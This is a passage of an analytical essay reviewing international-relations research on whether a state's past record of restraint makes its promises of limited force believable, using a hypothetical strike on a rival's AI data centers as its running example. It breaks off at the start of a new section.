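# Whether a Past Record of Restraint Makes Promises of Limited Force Believable

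## Threats, promises of restraint and what counts as a record

States that use force often announce a limit to it. The striking state names one thing it means to destroy, or one activity it means to stop, and promises that the attack will end there. Scholars of international relations disagree about what makes such a promise believable to the target state, and in particular about whether it helps that the striking state has kept such a promise before.

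Suppose a state bombed a rival's military sites some years ago, announced that it had finished, and stopped. Now it strikes several of the rival's data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies and governments train and run advanced AI systems, and again announces that it will go no further. The rival's government has perhaps a few days to decide how to respond. It must judge whether to believe the announcement and whether the earlier stop is any evidence that it is true.

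Both halves of the case are plausible. Under one proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance in AI. Attackers have also come back. In *Twice Bombed, Still Nuclear*, Gerami (2026) counted the campaign that the United States and Israel opened against Iran on February 28, 2026 as the second major one in under a year.

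### The promise inside a threat

Theory about such promises mostly starts from *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling pointed out that a threat meant to change someone's behavior has to leave that person a choice. "One more step and I shoot" will stop an intruder only if he also understands that standing still is safe. If he expects to be shot either way, he may as well keep walking, or shoot first.

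An assurance is the other half of a coercive threat, a promise not to use force, or not to use more of it, on stated conditions. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that every coercive threat implies one, even if nobody states it. "I'm going to kill you" implies none, because the speaker demands nothing and the victim can do nothing to avoid the harm. Pauly's example from statecraft dates from the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Asked what lesson Iran should draw from the war, a senior Bush administration official answered, "Take a number." Iran could not have worked out from that answer what behavior, if any, would spare it.

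How hard an assurance is to believe depends on the kind of threat. In deterrence, the threatening state wants the other side to continue holding back, and each day that the other side does so without being attacked supports the assurance. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make the other side act, which often require the threatening state to begin the punishment and continue it until the target gives way. "Move back a mile and I won't shoot" then needs a further promise that the threatening state won't demand another mile once it has the first. The target has no similar period of calm to judge that promise by. Schelling thought such a promise hard to demonstrate in advance, except through "a long past record of abiding by one's own verbal assurances".

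He made that remark in half a sentence and gave no example of a state with such a record. But the political scientists Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) quote it in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* as the forerunner of their theory, the fullest attempt so far to explain what such a record might do.

Schelling gave further reasons why the promise is hard to make. A demand to stay put is simple, whereas a demand to go back raises the question of how far. He imagined a Western expedition to relieve Budapest in 1956, when Soviet troops were putting down the Hungarian uprising. If the Soviets had begun to give way, the goal might have grown from Budapest to all of Hungary, and it would have been unclear where to stop after that. He also warned that starting an energetic campaign disturbs the situation, surprises the state that started it, and tempts that state to revise its aims midway.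 So a government can make its promise sincerely and later want something else, and the target knows this.

Some governments do not mean their promises of restraint. Pauly notes that Japan kept sending diplomats to negotiate with the United States in 1941 after Tokyo had already decided on war, because the appearance of bargaining can hide preparations for an attack. Other governments see a benefit in punishing a target that has given in. During the 1975 crisis over the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodia had seized, Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after he had secured the crew's release. He wanted to make an example for anyone else who might take hostages.

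Pauly calls the general difficulty the assurance dilemma. The steps that make a threat more credible make the promise of restraint less credible. A state with enough bombers massed to frighten its target into giving way also has enough to carry on afterwards. Cebul and colleagues make the same point about power in general. A stronger state is more likely to carry out its threats, but also more likely to return with new demands, because it expects to win a fight. They conclude that strong states most need a reputation for restraint, since their strength makes their promises of restraint less believable.

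### Two promises that are easy to confuse

The threats discussed so far give the target a way to avoid the threatened harm. The state that bombed the data centers may have left its rival no such option, because it did not first threaten to bomb them unless they were switched off.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling distinguishes brute force, which takes what you want, from coercion, which makes someone give it to you. Brute force has to overcome the enemy's strength but can ignore his wishes. Coercion works on his wishes, so he must be able to escape the pain by giving in. A limited strike, which the striking state says will end once it has met a named objective, can be entirely brute force. The objective here is to destroy the chips, which bombs can do without anyone's cooperation.

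A coercing state promises not to strike if the other state complies, while a state carrying out a limited strike promises to destroy a particular target and nothing more. Writers on credibility easily confuse these two promises of restraint. Yet a state can have an excellent record of keeping one and no record at all on the other, and the reasons for keeping them differ.

When a target complies, it hands over the thing in dispute, and the coercing state has little reason left to punish it. Cebul and colleagues argue that a state which expects to make demands again also has an incentive not to exploit targets that gave in, because doing so would damage its reputation and the next target would see no point in complying. Their concept of a reputation for restraint is therefore narrow. A state earns it by keeping the agreements it struck under threat and by making no further demands of targets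 that met the original ones.

A limited strike involves no agreement. The target conceded nothing, so the striking state loses its motive only to the extent that the strike destroyed what it was aimed at. If some of the chips survived, or the rival orders more and starts to rebuild, the original reason for the strike returns, and the state can strike again without cheating anyone who complied. Breaking its public word does it some harm, and it may care about that if it hopes that the targets of later limited strikes will not retaliate. But it does not lose what makes Schelling's record valuable to a coercing state, which is the willingness of future targets to comply.

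Evidence about whether a state kept its promises to targets that complied only partly helps predict whether it will keep a strike limited. It helps where it shows whether the state's leaders generally widen their aims when they have the upper hand, and whether they treat a public commitment as binding. Evidence that the state rewards compliance is of little use to a rival that has not been asked to comply with anything. Likewise, a state that has several times bombed a single site and then stopped has not shown that it would honor a bargain.

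In practice, states tend to make the two promises together. A state that announces a limited strike will usually add that it will hit much harder if the target retaliates. This is an ordinary deterrent threat, and it contains an ordinary assurance that the attack will end if the target holds its fire. The state may also demand that the target not rebuild, which is more troublesome. Schelling observed that when compliance means sustained good behavior, the threatening state needs a pledge or a hostage, or else must stay able to resume the punishment. A state that wants the data centers it struck to stay out of operation for years therefore has good reason to keep its bombers within range, and the rival has to judge its intentions from those same bombers.

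The target also cannot tell from the damage what the attacker wants. Schelling held that brute force and coercion differ as often in the intent as in the instrument, and that motives are often mixed. A burning data center looks the same whether the attacker wanted to destroy that building or to frighten the government into abandoning its whole AI program. In the second case, the government should expect demands, and more strikes if it refuses them.

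### Resolve, reputation and record

Resolve is a state's willingness to accept losses and risk war to get its way. Some scholars treat it as a lasting trait. Cebul and colleagues tie it to the particular dispute, so the same government may be highly resolved over a border province and hardly at all over a distant island. Restraint is compatible with resolve, because a state may be ready to fight hard for one thing and want nothing beyond it. Cebul and colleagues argue that a state can build a reputation for restraint without weakening its threats.

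A state's reputation is what others believe about its lasting traits because of its past conduct. Observers of the same conduct may form different beliefs, and they may apply them to the country or only to the leader who gave the orders. According to Cebul and colleagues, a reputation also fades as past behavior becomes less informative, sometimes gradually and sometimes after a shock. A state can have a reputation for restraint without having one for honesty. A government caught bluffing has shown that its threats can be empty, but it may still have kept every agreement it signed.

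Observers might believe a state's promise of limited force because of its record of restraint, meaning the past occasions on which it stopped when it could have gone on. A state that halted because it had run out of precision munitions, or because a stronger power told it to, has revealed the limits of its means and very little about its aims. Observers often cannot tell whether a state chose to stop, since a government that stops out of weakness will readily describe the decision as moderation. They also cannot tell on the first day whether a pause will last three weeks or ten years. And if the state never promised to stop, stopping does not show that it keeps promises.

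Cebul and colleagues offer Otto von Bismarck as an illustration. After Prussia defeated Austria, he declined to annex Austrian territory, and he later signed a series of treaties meant to persuade Germany's neighbors that it wanted no further changes. They credit this reputation with calming fears of Germany and delaying an alliance between France and Russia. The illustration is a loose one, because Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, and shared wariness of Germany was never the only influence on whether France and Russia allied. It is still relevant because Prussia took less from Austria than it could have and wanted other states to notice.

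The target hopes to learn from a record which of two kinds of state it faces. A limited-aims state wants only the objective it named, while an expansive state wants more and will come back for it when conditions are favorable. An earlier stop helps to tell them apart only if an expansive state would have been less likely to stop in the same circumstances, but an expansive state that planned to return later might well have stopped too. Scholars also disagree about how many stops are needed. Schelling asked for a long record. Cebul and colleagues think that repetition strengthens a reputation but that a single salient act may be enough to establish one. The state in the data center case has only one act of restraint on its record.

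### Two ways to be wrong

The target state has to act on its guess about whether the promise is true, and it can be wrong in either direction. If it doubts a true promise, it retaliates, the striking state responds as it said it would, and the two fight a war over an attack that had already ended. If it trusts a false promise, its remaining data centers are undefended and its forces are at ordinary readiness when the next wave arrives. *Why a Strike on Iran Won't Stay Limited*, a commentary in The Defense Post, describes how a "limited" strike could look from Tehran like a trap that would leave Iran less able to respond to the next one.

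Suppose the target believes the promise is true with probability p. Let D be the harm it suffers from doubting a true promise and U the harm from being caught unready by a false one, each measured against the outcome of the right choice. Trusting the promise leaves the target better off on average when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × U, or equivalently when p is greater than U / (U + D). If being caught unready is four times as harmful as retaliating needlessly, the target should trust the promise only when it is more than 80 percent confident. A past record that raises its confidence from 50 to 70 percent therefore doesn't change its decision, but one that raises it from 75 to 85 percent does.

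The assurance dilemma also applies here. When the striking state threatens a heavier response to any retaliation, it raises D, which gives the target more reason not to retaliate. But the forces that would deliver that response could also deliver an unprovoked second strike, so U rises too. Pauly describes giving in to a threat as a gamble in which the target is never certain and accepts more risk of betrayal as the punishment for defiance grows more severe. That holds for a target that can make itself safer by conceding. A target that has conceded nothing because nobody asked it to has a weaker claim on the striking state's restraint.

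Real governments have options between trust and retaliation. They can move chips out of the surviving buildings and put air defenses on alert while holding their fire. These steps reduce the harm if that trust is misplaced, but the striking state may read them as preparations for revenge. Schelling noted in his discussion of surprise attack that a state has more incentive to move first if it expects to be hit anyway. That fear can cause a limited strike to escalate even when both governments want to keep it limited.

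Much therefore depends on what changes p, and scholars disagree about this. On the past-actions view, states judge a threat or promise partly by what its maker did before. On the current-interests view, which the political scientist Daryl Press calls the "current calculus" theory, they judge it by its maker's present power and stakes. Most of the debate has been about threats. The review of Harvey and Mitton's *Fighting for Credibility* (2016) in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* describes it as a dispute over reputations for resolve, which most policy makers are convinced matter and several scholars are convinced do not. Promises of restraint have received far less attention. Pauly found that targets do consider whether a coercing state has broken its assurances before, but he writes that he has not fully investigated when such a state can gain a reputation for keeping them.

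## The case that states learn from past conduct

A record of restraint could make a promise of limited force believable in two ways. First, if states with limited aims stop more often than expansionist ones, an earlier stop is evidence that a state's aims are limited. Second, a state whose promises others believe could lose their trust by breaking one, so it may keep its word even when it would like to continue using force.

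### What a stop reveals about aims

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Here it says that the chance that a state has limited aims, given that it stopped, equals the share of all stops that limited-aims states account for:

P(limited | stop) = P(limited) × P(stop | limited) / [P(limited) × P(stop | limited) + P(expansive) × P(stop | expansive)]

Suppose the target sees a 50 percent chance that the state has limited aims. A limited-aims state stops 90 percent of the time. Otherwise, it returns to hit a building it missed, or retaliation draws it into a longer fight. An expansive state stops 60 percent of the time, because it runs short of munitions, gives way to an ally's objections or prefers to wait. After one stop, the target's estimate of the chance that the state has limited aims rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 percent. After a second,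 it rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24), or 69 percent.

The table gives the target's belief that the state has limited aims, always starting from 50 percent. If a limited-aims state would have stopped 90 percent of the time and an expansive state only 20 percent, a single stop raises that belief to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82 percent. If both would have stopped equally often, the belief stays at 50 percent, however long the record.

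| How often an expansive state stops | After one stop | After two stops | After one occasion when the state went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 60 percent | 60 percent | 69 percent | 20 percent |
| 20 percent | 82 percent | 95 percent | 11 percent |

So a record of restraint is persuasive only to the extent that an expansive state would have acted differently. A target that needs 80 percent confidence, as in the earlier example, would have to see four stops under the figures in the middle row, but only one under those in the bottom row. A stop is most convincing when the bombers were still in range, the air defenses were down, more targets were on the list and no ally was objecting.

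The middle row also shows that going on once hurts a state's credibility more than stopping once helps it. Limited-aims states go on 10 percent of the time and expansive ones 40 percent, so going on once cuts the odds that a state has limited aims to a quarter of what they were. A state that stopped twice and then went on would have a 36 percent chance of having limited aims, lower than a state with no record.

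The calculation counts each stop as separate evidence, which gives the record more weight than it may deserve. If the same president stopped twice because the same ally insisted, the second stop adds very little to the first.

### Reputation as collateral

A target might trust the promise without knowing what the striking state wants, if breaking it would cost that state enough. Let g be the one-time gain from going on after promising to stop. Let v be what the state gains in each period from others believing its promises, and d, a number between 0 and 1, the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. A state that breaks its word takes g now. If nobody believes it again, it forgoes v in every later period. Those losses are worth dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d) × v. The state therefore stops if

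g ≤ d/(1 − d) × v

Suppose a state expects to carry out a limited strike about once in five years, and gains 50 units each time the target believes its promise and holds its fire. Its average gain, v, is then about 10 a year. If the discount factor d is 0.9, future gains are worth 9 × 10 = 90, so the state will pass up a further round of bombing worth 40. Now suppose its leader has a one-in-three chance of losing office each year and doesn't care what happens to successors. For that leader, d is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and future gains are worth only 1.5 × 10 = 15, which is less than 40, so the bombing continues.

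The condition is fragile in other ways. If the first strike missed half the chips, g is larger. If others forgive a broken promise after three years, the 90 falls to about 24, and even the patient government keeps striking. A state that nobody believed to begin with loses nothing by breaking another promise. The record matters because stopping in the past gave the state a reputation to lose.

Game theorists worked out a similar logic for a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors and has to decide whether to fight each one. Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that if everyone knows which competitor comes last, the store has no reason to fight that one, so it has no reason to fight the one before, and so on back to the start. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, build on this game and give the conditions under which reputations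 form anyway. The players must be patient enough, and there must be either some chance that a player is of a type that always resists or enough doubt about when the series ends. A government that says a strike is the last it will ever need may mean to reassure, but it also implies that it will no longer need its reputation.

People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter had paid participants play a repeated entry-deterrence game and varied the number of potential entrants. Participants generally invested in reputations and profited from it, though some did not respond to the incentives as the model predicted. These were reputations for fighting off entrants, and the game had no equivalent of stopping an attack halfway.

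If a state has much to lose by going on, it will stop even if it is expansionist, so stopping reveals little about its aims. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2023) describes the same problem with resolve. Some leaders who are not very resolved fight because they know it will help them in later disputes, and observers cannot tell them from resolved leaders. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that this incentive matters only when the present stakes are low compared with the stakes the leader expects later. By the same logic, stopping would reveal the most about a state's aims when it had the most to gain by going on.

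If a state with expansive aims stops to protect its reputation, the target could be right to hold its fire, but it would be wrong to conclude that the state wants nothing more. If the gain from another strike later rises, for example because the target has rebuilt faster than expected, the same state may decide that striking is worth the damage to its reputation.

### The evidence from two centuries of disputes

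The arithmetic shows how much a government should learn from past conduct, but governments may not follow it. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) tested whether countries that back down invite new challenges. They used a data set of 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to open fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. This matters because a country that has just been humiliated may pick fights to restore its image. If the data didn't show who started each dispute, those fights would look like evidence that others had lost respect for the country.

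They gave a country a bad reputation if it yielded without using force, and a good one if it fought and won. They left out stalemates, compromises and defeats because the lesson of those outcomes is ambiguous. Egypt, for example, lost the Yom Kippur War in 1973 but showed a great deal of resolve by fighting it. Each reputation scored 1 in the year after the event and fell by 0.1 each year, reaching zero after a decade.

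A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. Part of that gap arises because some countries get into more disputes, which gives them more chances both to yield and to attract challengers. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for the number of recent disputes, the country that had yielded was still more than twice as likely to face a challenge. This effect is slightly larger than the difference between a pair of full democracies and a pair that includes a full autocracy, but smaller than the effects of many variables that realists stress.

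The finding held for the losers of crises in a second data set, for scores based on each country's whole balance of recent disputes, and in comparisons of each pair of countries only with itself in other years. The evidence that a good reputation helps is weaker. A country without a victory in the past ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before, but this difference disappears without the control for recent disputes.

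Backing down also made challenges from bystanders more likely, though the effect was weaker. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo excluded the country that had won the concession, the increase in risk fell from more than 100 percent to about 60 percent. The issue in dispute mattered even more. A country that had backed down over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while backing down over something else had a far smaller effect that just missed statistical significance. Disputes over a country's regime showed much the same pattern, but disputes over policy did not. If restraint works like resolve in this respect, a rival whose data centers have just been hit will more readily believe the attacker's promise to stop if the attacker once stopped after striking data centers than if it once stopped after bombing military sites.

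The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain had found that the success of American threats since World War II did not depend on whether the United States had carried out earlier ones. In *The Credibility Myth Revisited* she objected that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo do not measure reputation. She has a point, because they observe what countries did and not what anyone believed. A country might yield because its army has decayed, then attract challengers who see that weakness and never consider its record. Comparing each pair of countries with itself over time removes lasting differences between pairs, but not a weakness that set in shortly before the country yielded. Still, general weakness should invite challenges of every kind, so it does not easily explain why yielding over territory brings so many more challenges over territory.

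Scholars such as Press and Mercer, who doubt that reputations for resolve form in this way, rely on records of what leaders said during crises. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo answer that these records are the wrong evidence, because once past conduct has changed what a government believes about its opponent's interests, nobody needs to mention it again. Their example is the Argentine decision to invade the Falkland Islands in 1982. The foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over colonial remnants rather than fight for them. Argentine leaders discussed these precedents before the invasion, but a historian who read only the records of the crisis that followed would find no direct sign of them.

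Costa Méndez was wrong, because Britain sent a task force and retook the islands. A government may well draw the wrong lesson from past conduct. The example is also relevant to the data center case, where the rival's officials might never mention the earlier stop during the few days they have to decide, because it had shaped their view of the striking state before the attack.

### Records of violence and of honesty

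The bystanders in those disputes were learning from what happened to others. Crescenzi (2007), in *Reputation and Interstate Conflict*, modeled this kind of learning and found that pairs of countries between 1817 and 2000 were more likely to come into conflict if at least one had a reputation for hostility. Crescenzi, Kathman and Long (2007), in *Reputation, History, and War*, then asked whether such a reputation also makes escalation to war more likely.

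In their account, North Korea learns about the United States by watching how it treats Iraq. They score past relations between the United States and Iraq from −1 for extreme hostility to 1 for extreme cooperation. They multiply that score by how similar Iraq's foreign policy is to North Korea's and by how similar the two are in power. If, for illustration, those three numbers were −0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, Iraq would contribute about −0.5. They do the same for every other country and average the results. North Korea learns little from American conduct toward Canada, because Canada's policies are so different, or toward China, because China is so much stronger.

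The scores also fade. A dispute lowers the score sharply, but the effect then shrinks toward zero, faster the longer nothing happens and more slowly between countries with a long history. Under this model, the effect of a single stop several years ago would be among the quickest to fade, which is in tension with Cebul and colleagues' suggestion that one salient act may establish a reputation.

Crescenzi and colleagues found that war was more likely between two countries with a hostile history with each other, and also when one had a hostile history with countries resembling the other. Both results held when they limited the sample to neighbors and pairs that included a major power. But neither kind of history had a significant effect on the step to war in an alternative model, which accounted for the fact that only countries already in a dispute can go to war over it. They judged that model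 unnecessary and described its results as unusual, but the results leave some doubt about whether a violent record makes disputes more likely to become wars or only makes disputes more likely.

Crescenzi and colleagues argue that a long history of fighting makes it hard for either side to commit credibly to peace. Officials come to expect confrontation, hard-liners gain influence, and the people who keep the leader in power see compromise as weakness. Each government also learns about the other's strength and resolve, which should make a settlement easier to find, but they argue that the commitment problem outweighs this benefit. They draw on Michael Colaresi's finding that leaders who cooperate with a rival and get nothing in return are more likely to lose office. A leader who trusts a rival's promise and is then bombed again risks losing office as well as the remaining data centers, and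 so may need more convincing than the country's interests alone would justify.

A state can be violent and still be honest. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite the political scientist Anne Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) for evidence that states acquire reputations for honesty. Sartori's argument, a version of the collateral condition, is that when a state is caught bluffing, others discount its diplomacy in later disputes. It therefore has a reason to bluff rarely and to concede on small matters instead of making threats it doesn't mean. If this is right, being believed could be worth much more than the earlier example assumed, because a state might carry out a limited strike once in five years but relies on being believed every week.

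Research on alliances, which also depend on a state's word, gives this some support. *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016), an essay for a general audience by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, reports research showing that countries which keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms. But Sartori's argument is mostly about threats. If a state has always carried out its threats, its target has good reason to believe "we will hit harder if you retaliate". The target learns much less from that record about whether to believe "we will stop if you don't", unless the state has made that promise before and had a chance to break it.

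### Whose record it is

If the government that showed restraint has since left office, whether its record still counts depends on whether reputations attach to states or to leaders. Most scholars have assumed that they attach to states. Renshon and colleagues looked at 42 prominent works on the subject and found that 69 percent attributed reputation to the country and 21 percent to the leader.

They then ran two survey experiments, one on an abstract conflict between countries A and B and one on a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran, adapted from a war game at the Brookings Institution. Respondents learned that a country had stood firm or backed down in the past, either under its present leader or under a different one. The researchers measured reputation as the probability that the country would stand firm now if it had stood firm before, minus the probability if it had backed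 down. The difference was large even when the leader had changed, which shows that the country had a reputation of its own. Keeping the same leader added an effect about half the size of the country's. A change of leader therefore removes about a third of the total effect of past behavior, and more where the leader has more influence over foreign policy.

The same measure shows how much a record of restraint could matter in the Bayesian example. If expansive states stop 60 percent of the time, a state that stopped before has a 78 percent chance of stopping again and a state that went on has a 66 percent chance, a difference of 12 points. If expansive states stop 20 percent of the time, those chances are 77 and 28 percent, a difference of 49 points.

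Lupton (2021) argues in *Reputation for Resolve* that new leaders establish their own reputations, separate from those of their predecessors and their states. In a survey experiment in the chapter *How Leader-Specific Reputations Form and Change across Repeated Interactions*, participants judged a leader's actions against expectations created by the leader's earlier statements, and their first impressions persisted. The state's existing reputation and its interest in the issue also shaped what participants expected, so a new leader did not start entirely afresh.

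Unlike the experiments, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's historical data show no statistical difference in the number of new challenges whether the leader who had backed down was still in power or had gone. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a failure to find a difference in rare events is weak evidence that there is none, and both kinds of study find that the country keeps a good part of its reputation. The experiments measured effects more directly, but on members of the public. Renshon and colleagues suggest that leaders, if they reason more carefully when the stakes are high, would show the same effects more strongly. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

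How much a target can learn from past restraint depends on why the earlier government stopped. If a cautious president overruled the generals, the target can infer little about the next president. The record is a better guide if the restraint came from institutions that are still there, such as a law requiring a vote that the government could not win or a settled military doctrine of short campaigns. Renshon and colleagues make the related point that observers can learn more about the next leader from the last when both come from the same schools or social group.

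Suppose one informative stop has raised the target's belief that a leader's aims are limited to 82 percent, and then a new leader takes over. If the successor's aims are unrelated to the predecessor's, the target should return to its starting belief of 50 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance of that, its belief should now be 0.7 × 82 + 0.3 × 50, or about 72 percent. A target that needed 80 percent to trust a promise would have trusted the old leader's but should not trust the new one's.

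A new leader may also have less reputation to lose by breaking a predecessor's promise of limited force. New leaders can say that they never made the promise, and may expect others to judge them separately if they break it. A leader who inherits a good reputation may still want to preserve it, but one who expects to be judged separately has less reason to continue a predecessor's restraint.

### Restraint is not the same trait

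Almost all of this evidence is about resolve. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, 2020) criticizes the field for neglecting other kinds of reputation. An experiment by Cebul and colleagues is an exception because it studies a reputation for restraint.

The coding in these studies largely leaves out restraint. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo code a victory only when a country used force and achieved its full aims, as in World War II and the Soviet suppression of the Prague Spring in 1968. A country that fought for one village, won it and went home counts the same as one that fought until its enemy surrendered unconditionally. Crescenzi and colleagues count a limited strike as a hostile act, weighted by its severity, and restraint afterward lowers the score only by letting it fade slowly. A state that bombed its rivals three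 times, and each time stopped when it had promised to, would be scored as hostile.

There are a few hints that observers notice excess as well as weakness. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo mention studies by Paul Huth and his co-authors in which states that had been conciliatory in past crises suffered for it later, and states that had bullied their opponents often did too. They find the second result puzzling because a willingness to risk conflict should earn a reputation for resolve. It is less puzzling if targets also consider whether giving in would satisfy the other side. Goldfien and colleagues show that leaders can earn a reputation for resolve through their conduct at home, and they cite work by Andrew Kydd on how ideological moderation and the treatment of minorities affect whether foreigners expect a state to be restrained.

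Stopping can also lower a state's reputation for resolve. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo write that Saddam Hussein believed the United States would not accept heavy casualties to overthrow him. He based this belief on the American withdrawals from Lebanon, after marines were killed there in 1983, and from Somalia, and on the decision not to press on to Baghdad in 1991. The 1991 decision was an act of restraint, but he took it as evidence of weak resolve. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo do not discuss whether it also led him to think that American aims were limited.

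## The case that each crisis is judged on current power and interests

Saddam Hussein judged the United States by two decades of its conduct, but Daryl Press argues that leaders rarely judge other states this way once a crisis is under way. In his account, leaders who are threatened ask whether the other state could carry out the threat and whether doing so would serve its interests. If both answers are yes, they believe the threat, even if that state has bluffed before.

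Press made this case at length in his 2005 book *Calculating Credibility*. Mitton (2015), in *Selling Schelling Short*, quotes Press's claim that decision makers treat crises "as if they were sui generis", that is, as if each had no history. If Press is right, a rival whose data centers have just been hit will not consider whether the attacker stopped last time.

### What officials said to one another

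To test the two theories against each other, Press needed cases where their predictions differed. When a state keeps backing down while its position grows stronger, its credibility should fall if others judge it by its record and rise if they judge it by its power. He then looked at how officials on the other side explained their judgments at the time.

*The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) argues that German leaders in the 1930s believed British and French threats while the military balance favored the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted toward Germany. Britain and France had let Germany remilitarize the Rhineland and annex Austria, and at Munich in 1938 they agreed that it could take part of Czechoslovakia. The next year Hitler told his generals that their enemies were "worms" and that he had seen them at Munich, which suggests that these concessions had damaged the Allies'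 reputation. But he was trying to talk the generals into a war, so the speech may be better evidence of what he thought would persuade them than of what had persuaded him. On Press's reading, Munich may still have mattered because it changed the balance by removing a well-armed opponent from Germany's border. Looking at the balance did not keep German leaders from misjudging Britain and France, which declared war over Poland.

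The Soviet case is harder for the past-actions view to explain. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the United States, Britain and France six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin. He let that deadline pass without acting, and did the same with another he set in 1961. In his doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), Press used American and British archives to trace how officials judged Soviet threats from 1958 through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He found that Soviet credibility rose over those years. During the Cuban crisis, senior American officials were convinced that Khrushchev would answer any forceful move against Cuba by attacking Berlin, even though he had threatened the city for four years without attacking it.

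The same officials worried constantly about their own reputation. They feared that Moscow would read an American retreat as weakness, yet they did not read Soviet retreats that way. A state that launches a limited strike could easily make the same mistake about its restraint, giving great weight to an earlier decision to stop that the rival's officials never mention.

Khrushchev's record of bluffing was also, in a sense, a record of restraint, since he repeatedly held back from an attack he had threatened. Yet American officials in 1962 did not trust him or infer from his four years of leaving Berlin alone that he would probably continue to do so. His case is a weak test of whether restraint earns trust, though, because he had good reasons to hold back whatever his aims were. The United States had far more nuclear weapons, and an attack on Berlin could have started a nuclear war.

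That danger also complicates Press's finding. A government that faces destruction if it wrongly dismisses a threat will prepare for the worst even when it suspects a bluff. If four years of empty deadlines had lowered officials' estimate of the chance of an attack on Berlin from, say, 40 percent to 20 percent, they would still have planned for one and might have seen no point in discussing the difference. So if the records don't mention past conduct, officials may have ignored it, or it may have changed their beliefs too little to affect what they did.

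In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton object that Press, Mercer and a third skeptic, Ted Hopf, draw on a handful of cases from the years before the world wars and from the Cold War, and that critics of American policy then applied those cases to a confrontation between a superpower and a small state. This objection is weaker for data centers if the states involved are rival great powers. The evidence is also lopsided because Press studied the Berlin crises from the Western side. Lupton studies them from the Soviet side in a chapter called *A Reputation for Resolute Action*, and finds that President Eisenhower's early statements shaped what Khrushchev expected of him. Eisenhower's conduct at the Geneva summit of 1955 did little for his own reputation, because Khrushchev thought the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was really in charge.

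### When a promise to stop is believable

Press's cases concern threats. If leaders judge promises of restraint the same way, the target of a strike will believe such a promise when continuing the attack would be hard for the striking state or gain it nothing, regardless of what that state did in the past.

The collateral argument weighed the gain from going on against the trust that a state would lose by breaking its word. On the current-interests view, that loss drops out, because nobody will hold the broken promise against the state next time. What remains is the gain and cost of the next round. Let V be what the striking state would gain by destroying the whole target, r the share still standing, and c the cost of another attack. It goes on if

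r × V > c

Suppose V is 100 and c is 25. If the first strike destroyed 90 percent of the chips, another would gain only 10, which is less than c, so the promise to stop is believable. If it destroyed 60 percent, another would gain 40, and the target should expect a second attack. Suppose also that the target replaces a fifth of its original capacity each year. Within a year of the more successful strike, the gain from another attack would rise from 10 to 30, which is more than c. The striking state may have been sincere when it promised to stop, but the target could no longer rely on that promise.

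This makes a promise easier to believe after a strike that worked than after one that failed. It also makes a weak state easier to believe than a strong one, since the weak state would lose more in another round, as in the assurance dilemma. The target can make the promise more believable by raising c, for example with new air defenses. Moving its surviving chips to many small sites also raises c, provided that this doesn't save so many chips that r rises as well.

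The target can count destroyed buildings and the aircraft still within range, but V depends on what the attacker wants, which the target cannot see. A state that only wants to delay a rival's AI program has little left to gain once the chips are destroyed, but one that wants to cripple the rival's economy would also gain from hitting power stations and ports. For the second state, the calculation above leaves out most of the targets.

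The 2013 bargain over Syria's chemical weapons shows how much present interests might help make a promise believable. President Obama had called the use of such weapons a red line in 2012. In August 2013, Syrian government forces killed about 1,400 people in sarin attacks near Damascus, and Obama prepared air strikes. Many American politicians thought the country's credibility was at stake. In *Trump’s red lines mean nothing now*, Zakaria recalls Marco Rubio, then a senator, describing the outcome as "generational and reputational damage". Press and his Dartmouth colleague Jennifer Lind had already argued the opposite in May. Dartmouth's *Red Lines and Red Herrings* (2013) quotes their view that it "strains credulity" to think North Korea would take American reluctance in Syria as permission to conquer a major ally.

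Secretary of State John Kerry then suggested that Syria could avoid the strikes by handing over all its chemical weapons, and Bashar al-Assad agreed to disarm. Assad had reason to distrust the implied promise not to attack. Muammar Gaddafi had given up Libya's weapons programs in 2003, and the United States and its allies bombed his forces in 2011. But Obama had resisted intervention in Syria for two years, he had turned to Congress for approval, and his administration had spoken of an "unbelievably small" strike. He plainly did not want a war, so he could credibly promise not to start one. Assad may have reasoned this way, but that is a guess. Russia also backed him, and he seems not to have given up chemical warfare altogether. Mitton notes that international inspectors found compelling evidence of chlorine attacks in 2014, and that witnesses reported helicopters, which pointed to the government.

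### Why a rival's restraint may earn no credit

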